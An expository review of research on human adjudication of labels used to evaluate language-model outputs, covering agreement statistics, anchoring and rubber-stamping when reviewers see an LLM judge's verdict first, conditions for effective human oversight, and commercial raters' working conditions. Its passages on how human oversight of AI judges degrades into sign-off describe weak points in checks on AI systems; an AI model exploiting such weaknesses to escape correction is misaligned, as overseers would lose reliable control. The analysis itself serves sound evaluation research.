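# Does Human Adjudication Improve the Evaluation of Language Model Outputs?

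## How human judgements become evaluation labels

Language models write essays, medical advice, code and proofs. Much of what matters about this text cannot be tested automatically, so researchers and developers ask people to judge samples of it. Each recorded judgement, such as "correct", "unsafe" or "4 out of 5", is an evaluation label. When several people judge the same output, their labels often conflict. Adjudication is a further step in which one or more people decide the final label to resolve such conflicts.

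The reference label is the label that evaluators end up treating as correct. It may count directly towards a model's score. Researchers may also use it to test an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores the outputs of language models, before the judge grades thousands of outputs that no person will read. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that the share of papers at one large language-technology conference that used both people and LLM judges to rate the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. In such studies, a mistaken reference label misjudges the output and also raises the score of any judge that repeats the mistake.

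### One answer, from first label to score

*ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents that must fill a basket within a budget and use coupons, turns human judgements into labels in a common way. Suppose a shopper requests lactose-free milk, and one line of the marking rubric covers whether the milk in the agent's proposed basket is lactose-free. In the first-pass annotation, the initial labelling before anyone resolves disagreements, two people separately record Pass or Fail. If they agree, their label normally stands. If they disagree, an expert reviews the case and overrides both labels.

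The expert in this study reviewed 65 flagged decisions, including every one on which the two annotators disagreed. This is close to selective adjudication, in which the adjudicator re-examines only the outputs with conflicting labels. If both annotators had missed that the milk was ordinary milk, the expert would have seen the case only if it had been flagged for another reason.

The finished labels were then used to score LLM judges on 700 Pass/Fail decisions. If a judge marked the milk line Fail and the expert also rules Fail, the judge has caught a real error. If the expert rules Pass, the same verdict becomes a false alarm. The judge then agrees with the labels on one fewer of the 700 decisions, and its precision on failures drops, even though its output is the same. If a benchmark counts human labels directly, the ruling changes the shopping agent's pass rate instead.

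### Who fixes the label

Using a single reviewer takes the least labour. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models ask useful clarifying questions in computational science, one expert labelled 80 cases. The expert first practised on five cases that the benchmark's creators had already scored, and the team reworded the rubric where the scores differed. During the main pass, the expert flagged five other cases as ambiguous under the rubric and gave them best-effort scores. Because no second expert labelled the cases, it is unknown how many of the 80 labels another specialist would have changed.

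Several independent annotators can supply that information, and a vote can then produce a majority label, the one most of them chose without discussion. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had five people rate each model-written turn of a conversation. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items. On some others, only two chose the winning score. An LLM judge using a five-point scale matched the winning score 63% of the time when the annotators were unanimous and 34% of the time when only two agreed, so the judge's apparent skill depends heavily on how much annotators disagree about the items.

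In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of models that agree with users too readily, three annotators labelled items separately, discussed their conflicts, and then finalised their individual labels. Their final labels were unanimous on 269 of 297 items. According to the paper, this figure does not measure agreement between independent annotators, because they had discussed the conflicts before finalising their labels.

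An arbiter, like the shopping expert, is one person who settles a disagreement between earlier judgements. In a weaker variant of the role, an extra rater breaks a tie but need not be more expert than the original raters. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), two physicians rated the answers to part of the question set, and a tenth member of the physician pool added a rating where the two had not reached consensus.

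A discussion panel instead tries to reach a consensus label, one that the group accepts after talking. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two specialists each graded 48 attempted proofs from 0 to 7, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one grade per proof. Those grades became the standard for testing LLM graders.

Finally, a person may check an LLM judge. "Human in the loop" covers any arrangement in which a person checks or approves an automated result, so the term doesn't specify who makes the final decision. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes an unusual mixture of human and model judgement in hallucination detection, the task of spotting statements a model has made up. Two adjudicators re-examined up to 100 items on which the dataset's original label and two language models did not all agree. They first worked separately, though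 they could see the original label and both models' reasons, and then discussed their remaining disagreements. If they still disagreed, the label was decided by a vote in which the two adjudicators, the two models and the original label each counted once. With only two possible labels, the adjudicators' opposing votes cancel out, so the models and the original label determine the result.

Researchers use the term "adjudication" loosely. In classifying papers, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) counts majority votes as adjudication, along with expert rulings, third annotators, discussion and even keeping all the labels as a distribution. The narrower sense, in which an arbiter or a panel makes a new judgement, matters here because a vote only combines existing judgements.

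### Agreement is not accuracy

Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same output agree. Validity is how far a label captures what the evaluators set out to measure. Researchers can estimate reliability by collecting a second set of labels. Validity is harder to estimate because, according to Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, nobody can observe it directly, so dataset builders use agreement as a proxy. They add that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

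Labels can easily be reliable without being valid. Two reviewers who both favour long answers will agree consistently while their labels track length instead of correctness. The review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this example and another, in which user satisfaction can be a valid measure of how helpful an answer seems but not of whether its facts are right. So a label that is good evidence for one claim can be poor evidence for another. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation guidelines for LLM judges, draws on measurement theory for the general principle that validity and reliability concern how scores are interpreted in a particular context and are not fixed properties of a test.

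Problems with evaluation labels sometimes begin before anyone reviews an output. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, found that key concepts often lacked a proper definition. An arbiter cannot fix a rubric that doesn't define "safe", although a firm arbiter can make the resulting labels look consistent.

Even as a measure of reliability, raw agreement flatters reviewers when most outputs deserve the same label. Take two reviewers who each judge 100 outputs:

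| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A passes** | 80 | 8 |
| **Reviewer A fails** | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 of the 100. But A passes 88 outputs and B passes 87, and two people handing out passes at those rates without reading anything would often coincide. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two reviewers and unordered categories, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

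By chance, both reviewers would pass 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% of outputs and both would fail 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56%, so chance agreement is 78.12%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the reviewers had instead agreed on 43 passes and 42 failures, with the same 15 splits, raw agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.70.

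The low figure reflects real disagreement about which outputs failed. Of the 20 outputs that at least one reviewer failed, both reviewers failed only five. That is poor agreement for a safety test, which is meant to find failures.

Whether a kappa of 0.31 is poor depends partly on convention. Klie and colleagues list several published scales for interpreting kappa, and 0.31 counts as "fair" on one and "poor" on another. They call such cut-offs arbitrary.

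Kappa also doesn't show who was right. If an arbiter decides the 15 outputs the raters disagreed on, the model's pass rate can be anywhere from 80% to 95%. The arbiter doesn't review the 85 agreed labels, so any mistakes the raters share remain.

Two measures related to kappa appear often in this literature. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with more than two annotators, missing labels, and ordered or continuous scales. The intraclass correlation measures agreement between numerical scores. Its absolute-agreement forms give a lower value when one reviewer consistently scores higher than another, a difference that an ordinary correlation does not reflect.

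### What researchers have actually done

Klie and colleagues surveyed annotation practice up to late 2022. They collected 591 papers that introduced text datasets, and in 298 of these, people wrote or labelled text. Among the labelling projects to which adjudication applied, 34% took a majority vote and 14% had skilled annotators settle items by hand. Only two projects used a statistical model that weights annotators by their estimated skill. For 46%, the paper described the method unclearly or not at all. They consider their figures optimistic because the sample leaned towards popular datasets from leading venues.

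Those datasets served many purposes besides testing language models. Mei and colleagues focused on evaluation, reviewing 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer pieces of generated text. About 30% of the papers described how disagreements were resolved. Majority voting was the most common method, at 38%, followed by averaging at 24% and a consensus process at 17%. Averaging resolves a disagreement only arithmetically, since a 1 and a 5 become a 3 that neither reviewer gave. About half of the papers with more than one annotator reported any agreement figure.

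Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. They found that papers evaluating model outputs consistently reported less about their methods than papers building datasets. A paper that doesn't describe a procedure may still have used it, but readers can't tell. The researchers first had people code a small set of papers by hand, and those coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.52 on which form of adjudication, if any, a task had used. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is that anything below 0.667 is too unreliable even for tentative conclusions.

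A more basic gap is that few studies have thoroughly measured how the recommended quality-control methods, including adjudication, affect label quality, as Klie and colleagues caution. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reasonably expect adjudicated labels to be closer to the truth than independent ones, and cite Klie and colleagues in support.

### Dietz's dilemma

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Laura Dietz (2026) describes a circularity in letting one language model grade another. A judge with the same habits as the model under test may reward text for sounding like a language model's. Dietz argues that the two usual ways of adding a person to fix this are both flawed.

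When a human reviews a machine judge's score and corrects it where necessary, they see the score before forming their own opinion, and it pulls their judgement towards it. Later experiments have tried to measure this effect, called anchoring. At worst, it leads to rubber-stamping, the approval of a proposed label without critical examination. Reviewers can also show over-reliance, following machine assistance into an error they would not have made alone, or under-reliance, staying wrong when the assistance was right. The University of New Hampshire's essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* makes the same case and adds that developers often feed the corrections back into the judge as examples, which trains it on labels its own scores have influenced.

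If the human instead grades first, without seeing a machine score, the score can't anchor their judgement. But they must reduce a long answer to a complex task to one number without help. Graders tire, overlook details and shift their standards as they go, so their labels may still be bad even though they are independent.

The second half of the dilemma looks less strict than the first, because graders can be given other support even when the machine's score is withheld. The Olympiad graders did not see a machine's score, but they had the official marking scheme and a model solution beside each proof, and they had to write a justification for every grade. Experiments are needed to find out which kinds of support help.

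Dietz proposes instead that experts write down the pieces of information ("nuggets") that an answer must contain, should contain or should avoid, and that a language model only search the answers for them. In the paper's example, an expert reading about avocado farming in Mexico notes a rise in crime tied to the fruit's popularity. The model turns the note into a standard question, which the expert can edit, and shows which answers address it. Experts still read system outputs while choosing nuggets. Dietz concedes that this can bias them too, and advises hiding the systems' names and shuffling the order. Dietz presents a prototype but reports no test of whether the resulting labels are more accurate than those from the two methods he criticises.

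Higher agreement would not show that the human step improved the labels, since discussion and a shared machine suggestion can both raise agreement without making any label more correct. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) suggests two checks for whether reviewers are rubber-stamping the machine's labels. One compares the labels people produce unaided with the labels they approve. A difference would reveal the machine's influence, but not whether it made the labels better. The other plants wrong labels among the machine's proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. The correct answers are known, but the check covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

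## When a reviewer makes the decision and when they only sign it off

Planted errors can reveal rubber-stamping after it happens, but some review jobs make it likely from the start. The reviewer may have no way to change the label, too little time to read the answer, or a reason to agree with whatever is on the screen. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies on who answers for the mistakes of language-model applications. It distinguishes ceremonial review, in which a person formally signs off an output, from substantive review, in which they question the evidence and reasoning behind it and how certain it is. The surveyed studies repeatedly warn that review turns into sign-off when reviewers have too much to do or when the text is fluent enough to look right. Most independent tests of such oversight have used simulated conditions, so there is little evidence of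 how often review turns into sign-off in working organisations.

The two kinds of review can look identical in a finished dataset. A reviewer who approved all 500 labels may have checked each one and found it correct, or may have approved them without paying attention. Chaturvedi and colleagues make a similar complaint about governance committees, which can exist and meet without any record that they changed a decision. Counting overturned labels helps distinguish the two kinds of review, unless the count is zero.

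### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what a person supervising an AI system needs in order to prevent harm. They name four conditions:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation;
- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out;
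- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to do the job properly.

They argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. Their examples are factory robots and university admissions software, so the conditions need some adapting to apply to evaluation labels.

Causal power requires more than the option to reject. Suppose that, in the shopping benchmark, the product page doesn't say whether the milk contains lactose. An arbiter who can only choose between the annotators' two labels, Pass and Fail, has to guess. To make a real decision, the arbiter might need to replace both labels with a third, such as "cannot tell", or abstain so that someone better informed can rule. If nobody can settle the matter, the arbiter should be able to hold the item back from the benchmark. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that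 only seem to affect the system, like a broken stop button. The adjudicators in the hallucination-detection study had something similar whenever they disagreed, because their opposing votes cancelled out.

To have epistemic access, a reviewer first needs the source material, because they can't check a summary for invented statements without the document it summarises. They also need the rubric, enough expertise to apply it, and some idea of what their ruling will do, such as whether flagging an item removes it from the score. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the purpose. Experiments are needed to show which materials make reviewers more accurate.

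The job itself can undermine a reviewer's self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Someone grading their four-hundredth chatbot answer of the day may have the same trouble. Time limits also weaken the other conditions. A reviewer with a few seconds per item can't read enough to judge it, and in an extreme case can't enter a correction before the item disappears. Reviewers also need to judge independently, because seeing a machine's verdict first draws their attention to whatever supports it.

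A reviewer can also know that a label is wrong and leave it alone. If a platform drops raters who often differ from the majority, agreeing is the safe choice, so fitting intentions depend partly on whether raters can disagree without risking their pay or their jobs. Conflicting roles are another problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both pick the strongest candidates and correct unfairness in the software's rankings. A developer who adjudicates disputed outputs from their own model has a similar conflict.

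People who expect to explain their decisions may take more care, but if they have to write a report only when they override, approving is easier. The Olympiad graders had to justify every grade, which removes that incentive to approve.

All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues set no general threshold for meeting them. They also acknowledge that linking particular working conditions to these four requires considerable empirical research. Their account is therefore more useful for finding weak points in a review process than for certifying the process.

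### How much choice a reviewer needs

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) varied causal power directly. In the experiment, 274 people watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. Each flight ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the participant's group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or only one of them selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one failure before rating their own responsibility.

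Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than those in every other group. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four or six actions. Participants with one action also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had known less, although they had watched the same videos as the others.

The one-action screen resembles a labelling tool that proposes a label and lets the reviewer only accept or reject it. Participants could also reject the drone's only option, but doing so did nothing to save the drone, and they rejected it in only about 3% of decisions. The result suggests that a reviewer needs at least one workable alternative and that a long list of options adds little. The researchers warn designers against adding an obviously useless second option, since it gives the reviewer no more of a decision to make than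 before.

The group with one option, however, made the most accurate and fastest decisions, while accuracy did not differ significantly among the other three groups. This is unsurprising, since the simulated AI never removed the correct action in the nine scored rounds. If it had sometimes left only a wrong action, that group would have been forced to make errors. The study therefore does not support restricting reviewers to an LLM judge's verdicts, which are often wrong. Its evidence is also weaker because it measured how responsible novices felt in a simulation rather than how carefully experts check labels.

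### Checking a grader or grading again

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a task much closer to label review. In four workshops, 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience checked marks that a language model had given to student answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the model's. They soon found this inefficient, and many described feeling frustrated, bored or useless.

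When the participants designed their own interfaces, they tried to stop themselves from regrading. Two of the four groups left out the accept-or-reject decision on each answer and kept only a button to finish the whole task. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. All four added ways to sort or group answers, so a reviewer could start with unusual answers or with students just below the pass mark. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface should make clear whether the person is there to grade or to oversee, and should let them contribute meaningfully.

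That is sensible advice for running an automated grader, but less so for producing reference labels. Although grading every answer again is slow, it creates a second judgement to compare with the first, especially if the reviewer hasn't seen the machine's mark. If reviewers don't record a decision on each item, any answer they don't comment on counts as approved, and nobody can later tell which answers a person read.

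Where reviewers choose to look can also bias the result. Some participants looked for points the model had wrongly awarded, while one looked for students it had wrongly failed and found this more satisfying. Each search corrects errors in only one direction. If reviewers of a benchmark re-examine only the outputs that a judge failed, their corrections can raise the tested model's pass rate but never lower it. Adding a random sample of the passes would let them estimate how many errors they were missing. The workshops don't show which approach catches the most errors, because the researchers studied the participants' experiences and designs and did not compare accuracy.

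### Who controls the criteria

A reviewer who can overturn any label but can't change the rubric controls only part of the decision. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* with a tool called EvalGen. A language model proposes criteria and writes several automatic checks for each one, while a person marks sample outputs good or bad. The tool then keeps the checks that best match the person's marks. Nine industry practitioners used it to evaluate a model that extracted entities, such as company names, from tweets.

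All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags, but they interpreted it differently. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and so matched only the second participant's marks. The first participant could not fix this by marking more outputs, because all the candidate checks rested on the same misreading. Marking outputs gave this participant, in effect, no real choice, and they needed control over the criterion.

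Participants' standards also changed as they worked, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two, for example, first failed any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier marks. One instead stayed consistent by twice giving a bad mark to an output they didn't consider bad, which keeps marks reliable but makes them less valid.

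Some of these changes plainly reflect learning, since nobody can write a rule for hashtags before realising that hashtags will be a problem. The proper-noun change is harder to judge. If a person will read the extracted list and can skip a stray word, "most" may be the standard the participants should have chosen at the start. But if the list feeds a database that accepts only names, they have lowered their standard to suit the model.

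*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt and calls it overfitting, where the criteria fit the particular outputs seen instead of the task. Its participants became more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after looking at outputs. The study treats this as more worrying in domain experts, who had already set criteria from their own knowledge, than in lay users, whose role may depend more on reacting to what they see. A reviewer can test a new criterion by asking whether the output's purpose justifies it, without reference to how the model usually behaves, and whether it still seems right on outputs from a different model.

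If a reviewer changes the marking rule partway through, early and late labels can't be compared, even if the new rule is better. Suppose two models each produce 100 lists, of which 60 contain only proper nouns, 25 contain mostly proper nouns and 15 are worse. If the reviewer requires every item to be a proper noun for the first model but only most items for the second, the models get pass rates of 60% and 85% despite performing identically. Shuffling the outputs together would remove most of that false gap, but both pass rates would then mix two standards. Marking the early outputs again under the final rule fixes both problems.

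Shankar and colleagues suggest such regrading and compare it to teachers who revise a rubric partway through a pile of assignments. Settling the rubric on practice cases first takes less work. The scientific-conversation benchmark used this approach, but its expert still met ambiguous cases afterwards.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because people adapt them to the outputs and a new model produces new outputs. Their sessions with nine people are weak evidence for such a general claim. A benchmark doesn't need permanent criteria anyway, because its maintainers can compare models only under the same version of the rubric and regrade the old outputs when they change it.

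### The working conditions of commercial raters

Companies also buy human judgements from contractors on a large scale, and workers' accounts suggest that these jobs often fail the four conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, provides the broadest figures. It surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, whose jobs included evaluating language models and rating search results, and interviewed 15 of them. More than half of the workers with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for. Both complaints concern epistemic access. Some workers also said they had no way to give the nuanced feedback that might improve a tool, which limits their causal power.

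These percentages may not hold for the whole industry. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. Some respondents also had jobs other than judging model outputs.

A company can remove raters' right to abstain by changing their instructions, as happened to contractors rating Google's Gemini model. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting in December 2024, the contractors could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. The new guidelines told them not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the gap in their knowledge.

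Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. Someone with no medical training can judge whether a medical answer is well organised, so the arrangement is defensible if the note stays attached and analysts leave that person's rating out of any measure of factual accuracy. If they discard the note, they can't tell an uninformed guess from an expert's label.

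A time limit can also make raters less willing to check their work carefully if their pay depends on meeting it. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026), a communications specialist working on a contract for a leading AI laboratory said that the client had sharply cut the time allowed per task. Workers who ran over the limit lost their pay for that task. Under such a rule, a rater who stops to check a doubtful claim may not be paid for the task.

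Some raters evidently stop trying. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* summarises a September 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media into people who rate ChatGPT's answers. Companies had removed some of them for having AI do the work, which the project rules forbid. If such labels go undetected, a researcher who tests an LLM judge against them is comparing one model with another while believing that the labels came from people. A contractor who had worked for several firms admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. That contractor had full power to decide, since their choice became the recorded judgement.

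Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, also based on 404 Media's reporting, describes a project with better conditions, in which raters first summarise what the user wanted and then compare four answers. They must identify at least three points on which the answers meet or miss the expected behaviour, score each answer from 1 to 7 and justify their choice in writing. One worker reported earning more than $50 an hour, compared with a median of $15 in the union's survey. These steps make it harder to approve an answer without reading it, though a careless rater could still invent a justification.

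Much of this labour produces feedback for training models, and the labels may never appear in a benchmark. The press accounts also rely on a few anonymous workers. These sources are evidence that workers judge under poor conditions, but none compared the workers' labels with correct answers, so they don't show how many wrong labels result.

### Why control does not guarantee accuracy

One objection to the four conditions is that a reviewer can meet them all and still be wrong. For example, a chemist with the source paper, enough time, full authority and no stake in the result can misread a unit. If we treated that mistake as proof that the chemist lacked epistemic access, nobody could check the condition without already knowing the right label.

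A better reply is that the conditions describe control. Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by whether it reduces risk. They name improved accuracy as a different objective that one could put in its place, and although they see no inherent conflict between the two, they don't claim that one ensures the other. In the drone experiment the two came apart, since the people with the least control made the most accurate decisions. Control tells us whether the reviewer could have changed the label and can fairly answer for it. Whether their changes improved the labels is a separate matter, and it depends on two rates:

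change in accuracy = (e × f) − ((1 − e) × b)

Here e is the share of labels that were wrong before the review, f is the share of those wrong labels that the reviewer corrects, and b is the share of right labels that the reviewer makes wrong. If the reviewer signs off every label, f and b are both zero and accuracy doesn't change. Suppose instead that a reviewer receives 100 labels, 10 of them wrong, and corrects six of the wrong ones but makes nine of the 90 right ones wrong. Overturning 15 labels looks like substantive review, but accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87%. It would have fallen unless the reviewer made at most six of the right labels wrong, or about 7%. A log of approvals and overrides doesn't contain f or b. To estimate them, evaluators need items whose correct labels were established independently of the reviewer.

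## What happens when reviewers see the machine's verdict first

A reviewer with the authority, time and expertise to correct a wrong label may still leave it in place because they saw the machine's answer first. This anchoring lowers f, the share of wrong labels that a reviewer corrects. When several labels are defensible, even a careful reviewer can find the suggested label reasonable and approve it, though they would have chosen a different one on their own.

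### An experiment with 410 annotators

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a language model's suggestions change people's labels. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Their 410 annotators, hired through the crowdwork platform Prolific, made more than 7,000 annotations of quotations from two series of small-group conversations. One series, in New York, dealt with vaccination and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. The other dealt with problems in marginalised communities in Boston before the city's 2021 mayoral election.

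Annotators marked which themes applied to each quotation, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. They chose from 20 labels for New York and 41 for Boston. Five people annotated each of 200 quotations per city, and a label counted if at least three of the five chose it. The quotations came from people, but the researchers then used the annotators' choices as reference labels to score two language models on the same task.

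A control group saw only the New York quotations. Three other groups also saw the labels GPT-4 had picked. One saw them in a list below the quotation, another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated the plain list condition with Llama 3.1 70B, and also with GPT-4 on the Boston quotations.

The suggestions strongly affected the New York labels. The table shows the share of a model's labels that the annotators also chose, by how many of the five had to agree.

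| | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels, annotators working alone | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4's labels, suggestions in view | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |
| Llama's labels, suggestions in view | 65% | 53% | 30% |

When annotators knew that the suggestions came from AI, they rated them about as helpful as unattributed ones, and a majority still endorsed more than 80% of them. Highlighting produced the most unanimity, with all five annotators endorsing 38% of GPT-4's labels. Someone who saw only the finished labels might attribute that agreement to clear items and well-trained annotators.

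Annotators took longer when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, although the researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time. Annotators working alone spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York quotation, compared with 66 seconds when GPT-4's labels were highlighted and 78 or 79 when they appeared as a list. Some of the increase may come from an extra question that asked the assisted groups to rate the suggestions.

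The assisted groups in the New York experiment nevertheless felt that they understood the task better and were more confident in their answers. The researchers had also included test questions on which earlier annotators had almost all agreed. Annotators failed about 12% of these overall, with no significant difference between the groups. The assisted groups' extra confidence is therefore poor evidence that the suggestions improved their labels.

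The mix of labels changed too. Annotators working alone found four quotations in which someone had based their vaccination decision on data, which made it the rarest of three personal motives. When annotators could see GPT-4's list, they found 19 in the same conversations, and the motive tied for second place. The two sets of labels would lead a health department to different conclusions about why people got vaccinated.

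### Why the rise in F1 is circular

Schroeder and colleagues scored each model against the unassisted and the assisted labels using F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the reference labels, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both rates are high. Measured against labels from people working alone, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 over the 20 New York labels and Llama averaged 0.44. Measured against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions, the same answers averaged 0.79 for each model. For "health education and support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

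Suppose a model attaches a theme to 20 quotations. Annotators working alone attach it to 10, including six that the model chose, so the model's precision is 6/20, its recall is 6/10 and its F1 is 0.40. A different group sees the model's list first. They attach the theme to the same 10 quotations and accept eight more from the list, which makes 18, including 14 that the model chose. The model's precision is now 14/20, its recall is 14/18 and its F1 is 0.74.

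The rise is circular because the model's suggestions influenced the labels used to score it, so its score now depends partly on how readily people accept those suggestions. F1 would rise by the same amount whether the eight extra quotations were ones the first group missed or model errors the second group accepted.

A defender of assisted labelling could reply that 20 themes are hard to keep in mind, and that the suggestions reminded people of themes they would have missed. In that case 0.79 may be closer to the truth than 0.47. The experiment can't rule this out, because it had no expert answer key, and people from the same worker pool had shown only low or medium agreement in a preliminary exercise. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted annotators. The two models may have noticed something the annotators missed, or they may share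 a misreading. The higher F1 doesn't help decide between these explanations, since we would expect it under either one.

Independent human labels can expose this kind of circularity. Dietz and colleagues demonstrated this with 60 search systems from a 2024 competition and an LLM judge called UMBRELA. They used the judge's labels both to reorder each system's results and to score them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. With human labels, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72. The judge's labels and the human labels put 18% of system pairs in opposite orders, up from 8% before the reordering.

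Reordering the results improved the systems according to the human labels, but by much less than according to the judge's scores. If people had simply approved UMBRELA's labels, they could have missed much of that gap.

### When following the machine helps and when it hurts

Researchers need items with known answers to find out whether suggestions make people less accurate. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants classified patterns of dark and light cells. A simulated AI advised some of them, and its advice was wrong whenever a pattern was 60% dark. On those patterns, participants without advice made errors 4% of the time, compared with 32% and 35% in the two groups with advice. Since people working alone rarely made errors, most of the advised groups' errors were cases of over-reliance.

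Correct advice reduced errors. On patterns that were 40% dark, participants without advice made errors 13% of the time, and the advised groups made them 3% to 5% of the time. So the effect of a suggestion on accuracy depends on which items the machine gets wrong. A machine judge that fails only on items people also find hard reduces accuracy less than one that fails on items they would have labelled correctly on their own.

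Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, used a task closer to a real decision. Participants judged defendants accused of various crimes, with support from a supposed AI system either before or after they gave their own judgement. Incorrect support affected their judgements.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, tested how people use a language model's recommendations in a working organisation, not how they evaluate model outputs. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals submitted to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises. They passed or failed each proposal on five criteria, some factual (does a prototype exist?) and some subjective (is the proposal good enough to deserve a reviewer's time?). They worked against a timer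 of two and a half minutes per proposal.

Evaluators who could not see GPT-4's recommendations made the same decision as the model 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% when evaluators saw its recommendations and 75% when they also saw its reasons. It rose more where GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal (from 38% to between 60% and 65%) than where it recommended passing one (from 78% to 88%). GPT-4 was stricter than the evaluators, so its recommendations made them 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. If reviewers respond to an LLM judge in the same way, a strict judge will lower a benchmark's pass rate and a lenient one will raise it. Adding reviewers who see the same verdicts wouldn't cancel out that shift.

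Schroeder and colleagues had cautioned that crowdworkers might be unusually easy to influence. But the effects in this experiment were consistent across 72 experts (MIT Solve's staff, judges and affiliates) and 156 students. This makes it less likely that expertise protects reviewers from such influence, although these experts had only a couple of minutes for each proposal.

Agreement with the machine isn't necessarily a bad sign. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later paper from the same project by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, both groups that saw GPT-4's recommendations outperformed people who screened alone. This result is the best argument for showing the verdict first, since reviewers will usually improve by moving towards a machine that is more accurate than they are. But evaluators often call in reviewers because they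 don't yet know how accurate the machine is, and they can't learn this from the reviewers' agreement once the machine has influenced it.

### The rubber-stamp effect and the test with planted errors

Dietz and colleagues call the extreme case the rubber-stamp effect and compare it to Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people went along with a group's plainly wrong answer. They warn that as assessors tire, the evaluation increasingly matches the machine's labels, even though people appear to have supervised it.

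A milder version is harder to notice because the reviewer does make corrections. Suppose a machine labels 1,000 outputs and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who can see its labels corrects 30 of the errors and wrongly overturns nine correct labels. Errors fall from 100 to 79, so the review has helped a little. But the reviewer agrees with the machine on 961 of the 1,000 labels and leaves 70 of its 100 errors uncorrected.

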